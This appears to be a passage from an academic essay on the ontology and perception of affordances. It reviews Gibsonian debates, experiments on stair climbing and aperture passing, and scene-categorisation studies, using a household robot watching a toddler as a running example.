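Psychologists who think perception consists of building internal representations often start from a similar view. An example is the interface theory of Donald Hoffman and colleagues. According to Wilson's *Interface Theory Vs Gibson*, they assume that we perceive properties that don't depend on an observer, such as mass and spatial extent, and that the mind has to transform these into something that can guide behaviour. Wilson replies that Gibson's theory starts from a different account of what there is to perceive, so an objection based on Hoffman's assumption doesn't apply to it. This shows that Gibson needn't accept the assumption, but a physicalist will want a reason to reject it.

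A better reply is that premise 2 of this argument conflates what physics mentions with what physical facts determine. Physics textbooks don't list "nourishing" among the properties of matter, but the make-up of a glass of milk and of a person's gut determines whether the milk would nourish that person. Vetter argues that we shouldn't identify this affordance with the milk's ingredients, because foods with different ingredients can also nourish people, and someone can see that milk is nourishing without seeing the lactose in it. Affordances could thus be real without adding anything to the physical world, because they would be possibilities it already contains.

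The philosopher Colin McGinn doubts that anyone perceives such possibilities, writing that your eyes "do not respond to woulds and might have beens". Vetter answers that a disposition is an actual property of an actual thing, even if the event it makes possible never happens. But she assumes that dispositions are basic features of the world, which many philosophers dispute. McGinn's point is also more about perception than existence. So is Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's better-known argument that people infer affordances from shape, colour and texture. A robot that had to calculate from measurements whether a stool can be climbed could still use the result in its plans.

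The physicalist argument is a stronger objection to the claim that affordances are *values*. Vetter's defence establishes that the milk can nourish someone, but she deliberately leaves open whether a possibility must also be good or bad for the animal to count as an affordance. De Pinedo García thinks no list of facts could establish that something is good or bad for an animal. He says that calling a pond a better environment for a frog is different from saying it contains a lot of a certain protein, even if the protein is what makes it better. He models this on G. E. Moore's open-question argument in ethics. We can agree that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good, so "pleasant" and "good" don't mean the same thing.

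De Pinedo García also has a political worry. There are experts on matters of fact, but he holds that no expert ranks above the rest of us on matters of value. If affordances were both facts and values, then whoever was best at detecting them would be the final authority on what is good for people. This is a serious objection to using a robot's readings of affordances to measure what matters, but not to using a robot to work out whether the toddler can reach the tea.

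### Abilities that fail

Chemero supported his own relational definition with a different objection to dispositions. Turvey had written that dispositions never fail to show themselves in suitable circumstances. For example, salt that stays solid in plenty of warm, unsaturated water isn't soluble. But people sometimes trip on good stairs that they are able to climb. If abilities can fail in good conditions and dispositions can't, then abilities aren't dispositions and can't be the animal's half of each pair in Turvey's definition.

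Another objection, from Stoffregen, is that someone standing in front of a staircase doesn't automatically climb it: "Affordances are what one can do, not what one must do." A defender of Turvey could add the person's intention to the circumstances, so that a climbable stair is one she would climb if she tried. Vetter thinks this is still too strong, because a small toy affords grasping to a baby even though most of the baby's attempts will fail.

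She concludes that Turvey was wrong about dispositions, not about affordances. On her view, a disposition requires only that the outcome is possible, and possibilities come in degrees. A champagne glass breaks more easily than a rock, but both can break. This also deals with McGrenere and Ho's complaint that Gibson treated affordances as either present or absent, since a stair that is hard to climb affords climbing to a lower degree than an easy one.

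Chemero argued that affordances involve norms, because a person can fail when she tries to use one. In his doctoral thesis, *Affordances. Dispositions, normativity and content* (2015), Heras-Escribano replied that this confuses an error of action with an error of perception. For example, someone who trips on the stairs may have been right that she could climb them.

Chemero's argument succeeds against the claim that dispositions never fail. It doesn't show that affordances are unreal, and it gives little reason to prefer relations to dispositions that allow for failure. If abilities are functional capacities, as Şahin and colleagues read Chemero, we also need to distinguish functions from dispositions. Röhl and Jansen (2014) argue in *Why functions are not special dispositions* that a malfunctioning thing can keep its function but lack the matching disposition. For example, an adult with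 a badly sprained ankle still has legs whose function is to carry her upstairs, but they can't do so today. A robot needs to know this when deciding whether to fetch something for her from the bedroom.

If affordances come in degrees, so that even a rock counts as slightly breakable, then a locked cupboard may count as slightly openable by a toddler. Vetter allows that the cut-off may vary with context, which seems sensible, because a one in a thousand chance that the toddler opens the cupboard is worth modelling if it contains bleach and hardly worth it if it contains towels. But it means that the robot can't work out where to set the cut-off just from the facts about what is possible.

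### Too many affordances, and no definition of action

Realists also face the objection that they count too many things as real. Şahin and colleagues assume that every natural object has an infinite number of affordances. A step stool affords standing on, hiding behind, tapping with each finger and throwing through a window, and each of these affordances differs from person to person. If every combination of thing, agent and action produces a real affordance, and agents who don't exist yet also count, then the number of real things seems absurdly large.

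The argument that affordances are too numerous to be real depends on counting each one as a separate thing in the world. Every object in a room is nearer to the door than countless points in space are, but these facts don't make the room more crowded. Heras-Escribano can say that the stool supports an unlimited number of inferences without containing an unlimited number of things. Those who hold that affordances are relations can add that their view doesn't require affordances for agents who don't exist. So the number of affordances is no evidence that they aren't real, though a robot with finite memory will still have to choose among them.

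Borowiecki objects that ecological psychologists define affordances as possibilities for action, but Gibson, Turvey, Stoffregen and Chemero never define "action" independently. Stoffregen uses "behaviour" and explains it as what results when an affordance combines with a matching intention, so the definitions are circular. Philosophers can't easily supply the missing definition, because after a century of debate they still disagree about whether actions require intentions, decisions or causes.

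Borowiecki's remedy is to start from movements, which researchers can observe and measure without first deciding what counts as an action. He ranks movements from exploratory to automatic. On the same climbing route, a novice makes flexible, searching movements and an expert makes automatic ones. This breaks the circle for climbing and grasping. It doesn't cover being scalded or poisoned, which aren't movements by the person, so a household robot would also need descriptions of outcomes that don't mention affordances, such as "the toddler's skin touches liquid at 85 °C."

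### Whose mind would affordances depend on?

The most direct objection to premise 2 is that affordances are relative to an agent, and that whatever is relative to an agent depends on a mind. Mace's comparison with the edges of partly hidden objects gives a reason to doubt the second claim. Vetter makes the point more precisely, arguing that an affordance depends partly on features of the animal, such as its body and skills, but not on anyone perceiving it.

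Constructivists, who hold that living beings construct the world they experience, aren't satisfied with this. Some compare affordances to colours. *Enactive Pragmatism and Ecological Psychology* quotes the claim that the properties that specify colours have no physical counterparts outside experience. If affordances were like that, a stool in an empty room would not be climbable. But the comparison is weak, because colour plausibly has something to do with how things look, while whether a stool can be climbed has more to do with the climber's body. The same article quotes an ecological psychologist who says that nothing he does from where he is affects a chair in the next room, but that the chair affords sitting only relative to him or some other person.

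Enactivism is a related approach, which holds that organisms give their surroundings meaning by keeping themselves alive. *Imagination, ecologized and enacted* argues that organisms "co-create" affordances, and gives the example that your usual way of reaching for a drink affects which bottle in a pack you sense as most attractive. The example shows that you help to create the attraction, but not that you help to create the possibility of grasping the other bottles, which remain just as graspable. Gibson made the same distinction in 1979, when he criticised Koffka's much earlier account of the postbox.

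Sepúlveda-Pedro has a stronger enactive argument, which can be set out like this:

1. What a thing affords an organism includes its significance for that organism.
2. Only a being that can feel, and whose feelings are tied to keeping its body going, finds anything significant.
3. So affordances depend on the sentience of the organisms that have them.

He argues that a robot could satisfy the dispositional and relational definitions of an affordance. We could build one whose skills match the possibilities in a room, and it would exploit those possibilities efficiently. He thinks such a robot would not perceive anything, and concludes that the definitions leave out the organism's feelings.

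A realist can reject the first premise. A cliff edge affords falling to an unconscious climber as much as to a terrified one. *Individualization Without Internalization* takes a middle position, that meaning is part of an organism's relation to its surroundings and not something a mind constructs. For example, ants can walk along a razor's edge that would cut our fingers. This position accounts well for the difference between walking and being cut, but less convincingly for why being cut matters, which has a lot to do with pain. Heras Escribano et al. (2025) reject the charge that ecological psychology lacks the concepts to deal with lived experience, so the dispute continues.

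Sepúlveda-Pedro may be right about significance. Premise 2 can still be true if he is, because the robot can judge correctly whether the tea would burn the toddler without feeling anything. But if he is right, a robot that knows only what could happen to her doesn't yet know why any of it matters, and the reality of affordances doesn't support the argument for premise 1.

### The realism a robot would need

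A useful test for whether something is a matter of opinion is whether everyone could be wrong about it. Suppose the parents, the robot's designers and the toddler all believe that she can't climb the stool, and then she climbs it. They were all mistaken, so her ability to climb it was not a matter of opinion. Whether a berry is safe to eat is not a matter of opinion either, because a whole village could wrongly believe that it is safe.

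Some affordances depend on minds and still pass a version of this test. Vetter mentions that Bill Clinton is recognisable only because other people remember him. If everyone forgot him, he would stop being recognisable without changing in any other way. Still, one person can be wrong about whether a given crowd would recognise him. Similarly, a robot that misjudges whether a postbox is still in use is wrong about the world, even though people's shared beliefs and habits are part of what makes the box a postbox. Premise 2 has to rule out only that the affordance exists because someone perceives it or believes in it.

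Roboticists do not always define affordances so that they meet this condition. Şahin and colleagues distinguish the perspectives of an agent, the environment, and an observer watching someone else act, and they blame much of the confusion about affordances on writers who switch between these without saying so. For controlling a robot, they adopt the agent's perspective and treat an affordance as a relation that the robot acquires by acting and that exists inside the robot. This is a reasonable way to describe what a robot has learned, but if affordances were only that, a stool that no one had tried would afford nothing, and the robot's record of what a stool affords could not be wrong. A home robot watching a toddler is an observer, and her affordances must exist before the robot learns about them.

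So an artificial agent's ontology needs only a fairly modest realism. For a given thing, person, possible outcome and set of conditions, there has to be a fact about whether the outcome could happen and how easily, and the robot, its designers and the person concerned must all be able to get it wrong. This doesn't require Platonic universals, or a decision about whether two people see the same affordance in a pint. The case for such facts is strong, and none of the objections refutes it. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for possibilities, but this defence doesn't cover how much those possibilities matter.

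Household robots will face a version of the problem of the fruit that no animal can eat yet. Suppose a three-year-old cousin is coming to stay on Saturday. On Thursday, the robot has no information about her abilities and can't observe her with the kitchen stool. It can still record that anyone with long enough legs and good enough balance could climb the stool, and move it before she arrives.

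## How people perceive what they can do, and whether inference is needed

Premise 3 states that there is information by which an observer can detect affordances, for example that the toddler can climb the stool. Psychologists have tested this mainly on simple actions, such as stepping onto a stair or walking through a gap, because they can measure what a person can do and compare it with what she thinks she can do. People are quite good at judging what they can do. Gibson also claimed that they do this without inference, which is much more contentious.

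### Stairs measured in leg lengths

In the best-known experiments, published in 1984, the psychologist William Warren studied stairs. He expected a step's height in centimetres to matter less than its height divided by the climber's leg length. This is a body-scaled ratio, a measurement of the environment divided by a measurement of the perceiver's body. According to *Climbability*, Warren calculated leg length by subtracting sitting height from standing height.

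Warren ran three experiments on stair climbing. In the first, tall and short adults judged which steps they could climb. *Understanding Skilled Adaptive Behavior* (Seifert, Araújo and Davids, 2024) reports that the highest step people judged climbable was 0.88 times their leg length, whether they were tall or short. A mechanical model of the climbing body predicted this limit. In the second experiment, Warren measured how much energy people used on stairs with different step heights. They used the least when each step was about a quarter of their leg length. In the third, people looked at stairs and chose the ones they would prefer to climb, which had roughly the same ratio of step height to leg length.

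The table applies both ratios to three people.

| Leg length | Highest climbable step (0.88 × leg length) | Preferred step (about 0.25 × leg length) |
|---|---|---|
| 95 cm (tall adult) | 83.6 cm | 24 cm |
| 80 cm (shorter adult) | 70.4 cm | 20 cm |
| 40 cm (toddler) | 35.2 cm | 10 cm |

A household stair about 18 cm high is close to ideal for the shorter adult. It is 0.45 of the toddler's leg length, so she can climb it, but it is hard work. The 25 cm step stool is 0.63 of her leg length, which is still under the limit.

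The toddler's row is an extrapolation, because Warren tested adults. His limit also covers only stepping up on two feet, while toddlers climb with their hands and knees too. A robot that relied on the 0.88 ratio would conclude, probably wrongly, that the toddler can't get onto a chair with a 45 cm high seat.

In 1987, Warren and Suzanne Whang found a similar ratio for doorways. They had people walk through gaps 35 to 70 cm wide. Both broad-shouldered and narrow-shouldered people turned sideways when the gap was less than about 1.3 times the width of their shoulders. That comes to 52 cm for someone with 40 cm shoulders and 65 cm for someone with 50 cm shoulders.

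This ratio is partly a matter of choice, since people can squeeze through gaps much narrower than the ones at which they start to turn. It also depends on what other routes are available. In *Action strategies of individuals during aperture crossing in nonconfined space*, twelve people walked towards a goal past two vertical obstacles, which they were free to walk around. They did so when the gap was less than 1.4 times their shoulder width. To predict where someone will walk, a robot must therefore take into account both the width of her shoulders and whether there is another way round.

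### How a person could see the ratio

People don't carry tape measures, so there has to be some other way to get the ratio. One possibility is eye height. Suppose a woman's eyes are at height $E$ above the floor, and she is looking at a step of height $h$ at a distance $D$. She looks down at an angle $\alpha$ to see the base of the step and at a smaller angle $\beta$ to see its top edge. Then

$$\tan\alpha = \frac{E}{D}, \qquad \tan\beta = \frac{E-h}{D}, \qquad \frac{\tan\beta}{\tan\alpha} = 1 - \frac{h}{E}$$

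The distance cancels out. If her eyes are 160 cm above the floor and the step is 40 cm high, the ratio of the tangents is 0.75 from anywhere in the room, so the step is a quarter of her eye height. If her legs are half as long as her eye height, the step is half her leg length, which is well under the limit, and she doesn't need to know any height in centimetres to see this.

This works only if her legs stay in the same proportion to her eye height. In experiments published in 1987, Leonard Mark changed that proportion by having people stand on blocks 10 cm high, which added the same amount to their leg length and their eye height. At first people misjudged the highest seat they could use, but their judgements improved over the session even though they had no practice at sitting down with the blocks on.

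People can make the same kind of adjustment for their hands. Ishak, Adolph and Lin, in *Perceiving Affordances for Fitting Through Apertures*, asked adults to reach through a diamond-shaped opening while wearing a device that made the hand bigger. The adults adjusted which openings they were willing to try, matching what the enlarged hand could get through. This suggests that people don't simply store one ratio for life.

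### Body size stands in for ability

Leg length is a good predictor of how high a step healthy young adults can climb, since they differ a lot in size and less in strength. It is a worse predictor for older people. Jürgen Konczak and colleagues found in 1992 that leg strength and flexibility explained people's limits better than leg length did. Ecological psychologists call affordances that depend on such abilities "action-scaled". They fit Chemero's definition of an affordance as a relation to an ability.

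In 2003, Paola Cesari and colleagues looked for a quantity that stays the same across ages. They measured the height of a stair and the distance from the climber's foot to the stair's top edge just before the movement began. The angle defined by these two lengths was the same for children, young adults and older adults, even though they moved differently and had different limits. A climber who can manage only a low step therefore starts with her foot closer to it. This is good evidence that people of all ages use the same information while they climb. It is less helpful for a robot that must predict whether someone could manage a step, because the angle can't be measured until she has walked up to it.

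What people can do also depends on their experience. *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions* (Franchak and Adolph) combined six studies of infants walking down slopes, with 178 infants between 10 and 18 months old. Age accounted for 41% of the variation in how steep a slope they could manage, while the time since they had started walking accounted for 60%. So a robot estimating how steep a slope a toddler can manage would learn more from when she began to walk than from her age.

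Even where size matters, a static measurement can mislead. Franchak and Adolph describe a pregnant woman who came in each week to squeeze sideways through doorways. The narrowest gap she could get through widened as her torso grew, then narrowed after the birth. But at every session it was smaller than her torso, because she could compress her body. By contrast, people walking straight through a gap need more room than the width of their shoulders, because they sway from side to side.

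### From a limit to a curve

A single limit implies that a person always succeeds on one side of it and always fails on the other. Franchak and Adolph propose measuring the probability of success at each size instead. For a gap of width $w$, they fit the curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\left(\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The person gets through half the time when the gap has width $\mu$, and a larger $\sigma$ makes the curve rise more gradually. Their two examples are a narrow-shouldered woman ($\mu$ = 46.6 cm, $\sigma$ = 0.7 cm) and a broad-shouldered man ($\mu$ = 55.2 cm, $\sigma$ = 1.4 cm), who both tried to walk through without turning. These numbers give the following widths.

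| Chance of getting through without turning | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46.0 cm | 54.0 cm |
| 50% | 46.6 cm | 55.2 cm |
| 72% | 47.0 cm | 56.0 cm |
| 98% | 48.0 cm | 58.0 cm |

The woman goes from usually failing to almost always succeeding within 2 cm, so a sharp limit would describe her fairly well. The man needs 4 cm to make the same change. Success at other actions may never be certain. An infant who has just learned to walk might fall on one attempt in five even on flat ground, so her success rate would start at 80% and drop as the slope gets steeper.

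These curves quantify Vetter's suggestions that possibilities come in degrees and that the cut-off may vary with context. A 50% chance of getting through is worth taking if the worst outcome is getting stuck in a doorway, but not if it is falling off a ledge. In experiments that Franchak and Adolph review, 17-month-old infants, college-aged adults and adults over 65 were all more cautious on ledges than in doorways.

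What a person can do and what she will try therefore follow different curves, and Ishak and colleagues measured both. Fourteen adults reached for sweets through openings of different sizes, and on each trial they succeeded, failed or declined to try. If someone faces the same opening 20 times, declines 8 times and succeeds on 6 of the other 12, she attempts it 60% of the time and succeeds on 50% of her attempts. The adults often tried openings that were too small, probably because failing did them little harm. Mistakes can be more harmful for young children, and Ishak and colleagues note that trapped heads and hands are a serious cause of accidental injury among them.

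If a toddler is likely to try to put her head between banisters that are too close together for it to fit, the gap is a hazard, and a model that includes only the actions she can complete would omit it.

### Judging what someone else can do

In all these experiments people judged their own abilities, but the robot has to judge the toddler's. Some evidence suggests that people can judge each other's abilities from an early age. In 1995 Philippe Rochat asked adults and children aged three to five what they could reach and what another person could reach, and even the youngest made some allowance for the difference. In 1999 Thomas Stoffregen and colleagues asked observers which seats a tall actor and a short actor could use. The observers' answers varied with the actor's body, so they weren't just reporting what they could sit on themselves.

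This is promising for the robot because an outside observer can get the relevant information. But the observers all had human bodies, and they may have started from their own abilities and adjusted for size. The robot can't do that, so these studies only partly support premise 4.

### Does "picking up" information explain anything?

Gibson held that the light reaching a moving observer contains information about affordances, and that the observer "picks up" this information without inference. The best-known attack on this idea is *How direct is visual perception?* (1981), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They argued that "picking up" explains nothing unless there is some restriction on what people can pick up. All shoes, and nothing else, have the property of being a shoe, so without a restriction we can "explain" how people recognise shoes by saying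 that they pick up this property. We can explain in the same way how an art expert recognises a genuine Leonardo, or how anyone recognises anything else.

So we need to restrict what counts as picking something up. Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed separating two things that normally occur together and seeing which one the perceiver responds to. A hologram produces the light that would come from an object, and people see the object even though it isn't there. Turning off the lamp removes the light but leaves the object, and people see nothing. The eye therefore detects properties of the light.

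The rest of the argument can be set out like this:

1. In vision, people directly detect only properties of light.
2. Those properties are correlated with properties of the surroundings.
3. A correlation is no use to a perceiver unless something in her takes account of it.
4. The only known way to take account of it is to represent the correlation and draw an inference from it.
5. So seeing the surroundings involves inference.

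They thought affordances made matters worse for Gibson. There may be laws about how a surface's texture structures light, but presumably none about how edible things structure it, since bread and oysters look nothing alike. At best, things that share an affordance often share a shape or colour, and people can infer the affordance from that.

Step 4 is the weakest because it rests on the lack of a rival explanation, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's own discussion shows how much a detector can do without inference. They point out that a speedometer responds to a change of position without remembering the earlier position. They also accept that the eye might detect patterns spread over space and time, as Gibson thought, and leave it to experiments to determine which ones. Still, they were right that Gibson owed an account of the process. Gibson himself had said in an unpublished seminar note, *The Problem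 of Information Pickup* (1975), that his group at Cornell had not agreed on what form the activity of perceiving takes.

Turvey, Reed, Mace and the psychologist Robert Shaw wrote a long reply in the same journal. One of their arguments turned the demand for an explanation back on the inferential theory, which they said assumes intelligence that science can never explain. To infer from patterns of light that there is an obstacle ahead, an animal must already have the concept of an obstacle and some hypotheses about what obstacles look like. If it got these by inference, it needed earlier concepts and hypotheses, and so on.

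The regress is a fair challenge to a theory that everything is inferred, but Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that inferences have to start from something that isn't inferred. Evolution could also have built useful assumptions into nervous systems without any ancestor having reasoned its way to them. Engineers can avoid the regress by giving a robot its starting assumptions or training it on examples.

The reply's other main argument is that laws do connect light to affordances. Its central example is the marsh periwinkle, a snail that climbs plant stems to escape the incoming tide. Turvey and his colleagues guess that the snail responds to upright, opaque surfaces of a certain height and width. One law links a pattern in the light to such a surface, and a second links the surface to being climbable. Together they link the light to the affordance, so the snail doesn't have to infer anything.

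The second law holds only where the snail lives. In a salt marsh, most upright things of the right size are stems, but in a kitchen they could be mops, bottles or many other things. Turvey and his colleagues would answer that laws need apply only under the right conditions, as with many laws in physics. But then a perceiver who moves between a marsh and a kitchen needs some way to tell which laws apply.

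Their case is better for collisions, which David Lee had analysed. Suppose a person walks at speed $v$ towards a chair of width $s$ at a distance $D$. The chair fills a visual angle $\theta$ of about $s/D$, and the angle grows as she approaches:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx \frac{sv}{D^2}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\theta}{d\theta/dt} \approx \frac{D}{v}$$

The quantity $\tau$ is the time left before she hits the chair at her current speed. If the chair is 50 cm wide and 4 m away, and she walks at 1 m per second, the angle is 0.125 radians and grows by about 0.031 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives about 4 seconds. She could get $\tau$ from the light without knowing the chair's size, her distance from it or her speed. A mechanism that slowed an animal down in response to $\tau$ would avoid collisions, and it is hard to see what calling the process an inference would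 add.

The two sides were also partly discussing different things. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain how people come to believe that something is a shoe. Turvey and his colleagues wanted to explain how animals guide their movements, and they accepted that inference plays a part in the rest of mental life. Turvey and Carello (1985) later distinguished between kinds of information. A car's licence plate, its shadow and the flowing pattern of light it produces as it moves all provide information about the car, but only the flowing pattern is of the lawful kind at the centre of Gibson's programme. Turvey and Carello thought that ecological psychologists should understand this kind first. The name engraved on the urn is more like the licence plate, so even a complete theory of lawful information would not explain it.

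### The visual cliff and the glass door

Any theory of how people perceive affordances also has to explain how they get them wrong. Glass provides two good examples.

In 1960 Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk published their experiments with the "visual cliff", a table with a sheet of strong glass over a drop. On one side a patterned surface lay directly under the glass, and on the other it lay well below. Of 36 infants between 6 and 14 months old, 27 crawled off the board between the two sides. All 27 crossed the shallow side, and only three crawled onto the deep side. The glass would have held them, so most of the infants avoided a drop they couldn't have fallen into.

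An adult who walks into a closed glass door makes the opposite mistake from the infants, taking a barrier for an opening rather than a floor for a drop. James Gibson attributed both errors to the light, which reached the eye just as it would have through air. He added that a little dust on the door would have prevented the accident.

Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss the case of a bird that flies into a window. Gibson's followers say that the bird failed to pick up the information that specifies a window. But a person might receive the same light and recognise the window, because people know more about windows than birds do. If the same light is enough for one perceiver but not another, the difference must lie in what they do with it.

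The word "directly" also creates a dilemma. If people can directly perceive only what is really there, then the woman at the door wasn't directly perceiving an opening, and defenders of the theory have to explain what she was doing instead. If people can directly perceive an opening that isn't there, defenders have to explain what went wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubt that perception and misperception could work by different mechanisms.

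Turvey and his colleagues responded that many so-called errors aren't errors. A straight stick half under water ought to look bent, because water bends light, and a visual system that showed it as straight would be worse. An animal can also keep exploring until the situation becomes clear. Favela defends a later version of this reply, which holds that the supposed problem of illusion disappears once we treat perception as inseparable from action.

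That may be right about the stick, but it doesn't explain the door. The woman who walks into it is already acting, and the collision is good evidence that she made a mistake. She could have noticed a reflection or put out a hand, but she stopped looking because the doorway seemed clear. We still need to know why a limited sample of light made it seem clear.

The glass door shows that the light reaching someone's eyes at a given moment may be consistent with two quite different affordances. Premise 3 still holds if it means only that an observer can usually get enough information somehow. The adult could touch the glass. A robot with an ultrasonic sensor could detect it from across the room, because sound bounces off it, and warn her before she got there.

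### Real but inferred

Premise 3 doesn't mention inference, and the argument for an agent's ontology doesn't need Gibson's stronger claim. Whether a thing exists and how someone finds out about it are separate questions. For example, a doctor infers from an X-ray that a bone is broken, but the break is still real. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that an inferential theory of perception is compatible with realism about what people perceive, as long as the inferences are sound. Shaw, Turvey and Mace, on the other side of the dispute, want a theory that identifies what people perceive with objects that are present even when nobody is perceiving. An inferential theory can meet that requirement too.

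A robot makes an inference if it judges whether a toddler can climb a stool by measuring the stool's height (25 cm) and the toddler's legs (40 cm), dividing the first by the second, and comparing the result with a threshold of 0.88. A neural network trained on videos of climbing children might reach the same answer without any step that looks like division. Engineers can choose between these designs by testing which makes fewer mistakes, even if psychologists haven't settled whether perception is direct.

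The dispute helps show where a robot will need more than good sensors. It can measure the geometry of steps, gaps and approaching obstacles, and the experiments give it reasonable first guesses about what people can do with them. To tell water from acid, the robot needs a label, a chemical sensor or knowledge of where the bottle came from. For the urn, it would have to read the engraving or ask.

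## Whether people sort the world by what it affords

Premise 1, that what matters to people in their surroundings is what those surroundings afford them, is partly a claim about values and partly about psychology. The psychological part predicts that people group places, objects and situations more by the actions they allow than by appearance, name or social meaning. People's ability to judge whether they could climb a stair doesn't show this, because they may not think of stairs mainly as things to climb. Researchers have tested the prediction most thoroughly with photographs of places.

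### Comparing ways of grouping things

Most of these researchers use representational similarity analysis, which compares two descriptions of the same things by checking whether the same ones are alike in both. For example, an upturned bucket is like a step stool if we describe objects by what a toddler can do with them, because she can climb on both, but it is like a saucepan if we describe them by shape. If a woman arranges photographs of the three with similar things close together and puts the bucket next to the stool, the distances between her photographs match the description by action better than the description by shape.

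With more things, researchers put the distance between every pair into a grid, called a representational dissimilarity matrix. If $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the list of measurements for thing $i$, a common choice of distance is one minus the correlation between two lists:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{x}_j)$$

Thirty things give 435 pairs. The correlation between two grids measures how well the two descriptions agree. Researchers can also build a grid from brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue, and two pictures count as similar if they produce similar patterns across those blocks.

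Descriptions often overlap. For example, kitchens contain ovens and afford cooking. Researchers therefore calculate how much of the variation in people's judgements all the descriptions explain together, then how much they explain when one is left out. The difference is the omitted description's unique contribution.

### Places grouped by function

Greene, Baldassano and colleagues (2016), in *Visual scenes are categorized by function*, ran 5 million trials in which people decided whether two photographs, drawn from 311 categories of place, showed the same category. They compared the answers with several descriptions of the places, including the actions that people said could be carried out there, the objects present, and visual features computed by a neural network. Possible actions explained 85.5% of the variation that the descriptions together could explain, and nearly half of it could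 be explained only by actions.

*Category systems for real-world scenes* raises two objections. One is that the 311 categories were narrow, while some of the rival descriptions, such as those based on a scene's overall layout, were designed for much broader distinctions. Layout might be enough to tell a beach from a street, and actions might matter only for telling one kind of shop from another. This limits how far the result generalises. The other is that people have to pick out objects and spaces before they can work out what to do with them. That may be true of the order in which the brain does things, but people's categories could still follow actions that they infer from objects.

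Another concern is that people supplied the action labels. Someone who writes "praying" under a photograph of a church has probably recognised the church first, so the action labels may already depend on the categories they are supposed to explain. But people also supplied the object labels, which added almost nothing, so human labelling can't be the only reason the action labels did so well.

Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, reduced the overlap by choosing 30 categories of place whose descriptions by actions, objects and neural network features agreed as little as possible. Twenty people arranged the pictures on a screen, putting similar ones together by whatever standard they liked. On average, their arrangements correlated 0.29 with actions, 0.26 with network features and 0.16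 with objects. The difference between actions and network features could easily be chance, although actions were the best match for 12 of the 20 people.

The same people looked at the pictures in a scanner. Groen and her colleagues focused on brain areas that respond strongly to scenes, including the parahippocampal place area and the occipital place area. The percentages below are shares of the variation that the three descriptions explained together.

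| Explained by | Same or different, 311 categories (2016) | Free arrangement, 30 categories (2018) | Parahippocampal place area (2018) | Occipital place area (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 45.2% | 37.6% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Network features only | 7.1% | 29.0% | 71.1% | 68.9% |
| Objects only | 0.3% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| More than one of these | 47.4% | 32.0% | 23.3% | 26.2% |

In the arrangement task, the three descriptions together explained 50.3% of the variation in the average arrangement, leaving about half unexplained. Actions alone accounted for about 19% of the total variation (0.376 × 50.3%), more than either of the other two descriptions. An agent that modelled only what people can do in a place would therefore still get many of their groupings wrong.

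### Six ways of moving

The last two columns of the table fit poorly with the idea that the brain's scene areas encode affordances. People in the scanner had been asked to watch a cross in the middle of the screen, so they may not have paid much attention to the scenes. To check, Groen and colleagues had eight people silently name each scene instead. The network features then matched the scene areas even better, and actions still contributed very little of their own.

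Activity in two regions elsewhere in the brain did track possible actions. However, most of the categories that stood out there had photographs of people doing things, so those regions may have been responding to bodies or movement. The regions' activity also didn't correlate with how participants had arranged the pictures.

Seven years later, Groen led a team that reached a different result. Bartnik and colleagues (2025), in *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior*, studied only six ways of moving through a place: walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating and climbing. An early report on the project, Bartnik and Groen's *Humans and CNNs see differently* (2023), describes 231 photographs, split equally among indoor places, natural landscapes and built outdoor places. None showed prominent people, animals or objects, which avoids the problem with the 2018 photographs.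 The researchers recruited 152 people online, and about 22 of them labelled each photograph for each property. A place that 20 of 22 people called walkable scored 0.91 for walking, and its six scores together made up its description by action.

The places fell into clusters that differed along at least three dimensions. In the early report, one dimension set apart places for swimming and boating, another did so for cycling and driving, and a third for climbing. Walking fell in the middle. The action labels correlated only 0.30 on average with people's labels for objects, materials, scene category and general properties, while those other labels correlated 0.61 with one another. According to the conference abstract *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* (2024), the other properties together explained only about 20% of the variation in the action labels.

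This is useful evidence for a robot's designers, because it means a list of what is in a place is a poor substitute for information about how people could move through it. It is weaker evidence for premise 1, because the researchers asked people about actions directly, so the clusters don't show how people would sort the photographs unprompted.

The team scanned people (12 in the early report, 20 in the 2024 abstract) as they viewed 90 of the photographs. Each person viewed them while labelling actions, while labelling objects and while doing an unrelated task in the middle of the screen. Bartnik and colleagues conclude that scene areas represent the possible ways of moving whatever task the person is doing, and that this representation is independent of objects, materials and the other properties. An earlier version of the paper, *Distinct representation of navigational action affordances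 in human behavior*, makes the more cautious claim that the other properties "only partly" explain the pattern.

Descriptions of the task's role also conflict somewhat. The 2024 abstract calls the representations task-dependent because the scene areas matched people's labels better when participants were labelling actions or objects than when they were doing the unrelated task. Both descriptions could be right if the pattern is present during every task but stronger during some. *Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025), a follow-up, used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity at the scalp. It reports that signals related to ways of moving appear within 200 milliseconds of seeing a picture.

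Bartnik and Groen suggest that earlier studies conflicted because they sampled different actions and environments and defined affordances differently, which may explain why the two projects disagreed. The 2018 list of actions was much broader, and its clusters included sports and transportation. A swimming pool and a tennis court are both for sport, but people move through them in different ways. So the scene areas may represent where a body can go rather than what a place is for. *Representation of navigational affordances and ego-motion in the occipital place area* fits this explanation. Its participants watched scenes as if moving through them, with an open doorway on the left, on the right or on both sides, and the occipital place area represented where the doorways were.

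If this explanation is right, the brain evidence supports affordances in a fairly narrow sense. It applies to seeing the glass door to the garden as a way out of the kitchen, but not to seeing the kitchen as a place to make tea.

### Where the neural networks fell short

Bartnik and colleagues also tested whether neural networks group places as people do. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes, or on other visual tasks, matched people's judgements about objects better than those about ways of moving. Training networks directly on the action labels improved the match, as did using language representations that emphasised actions, but no network fully captured what people perceived.

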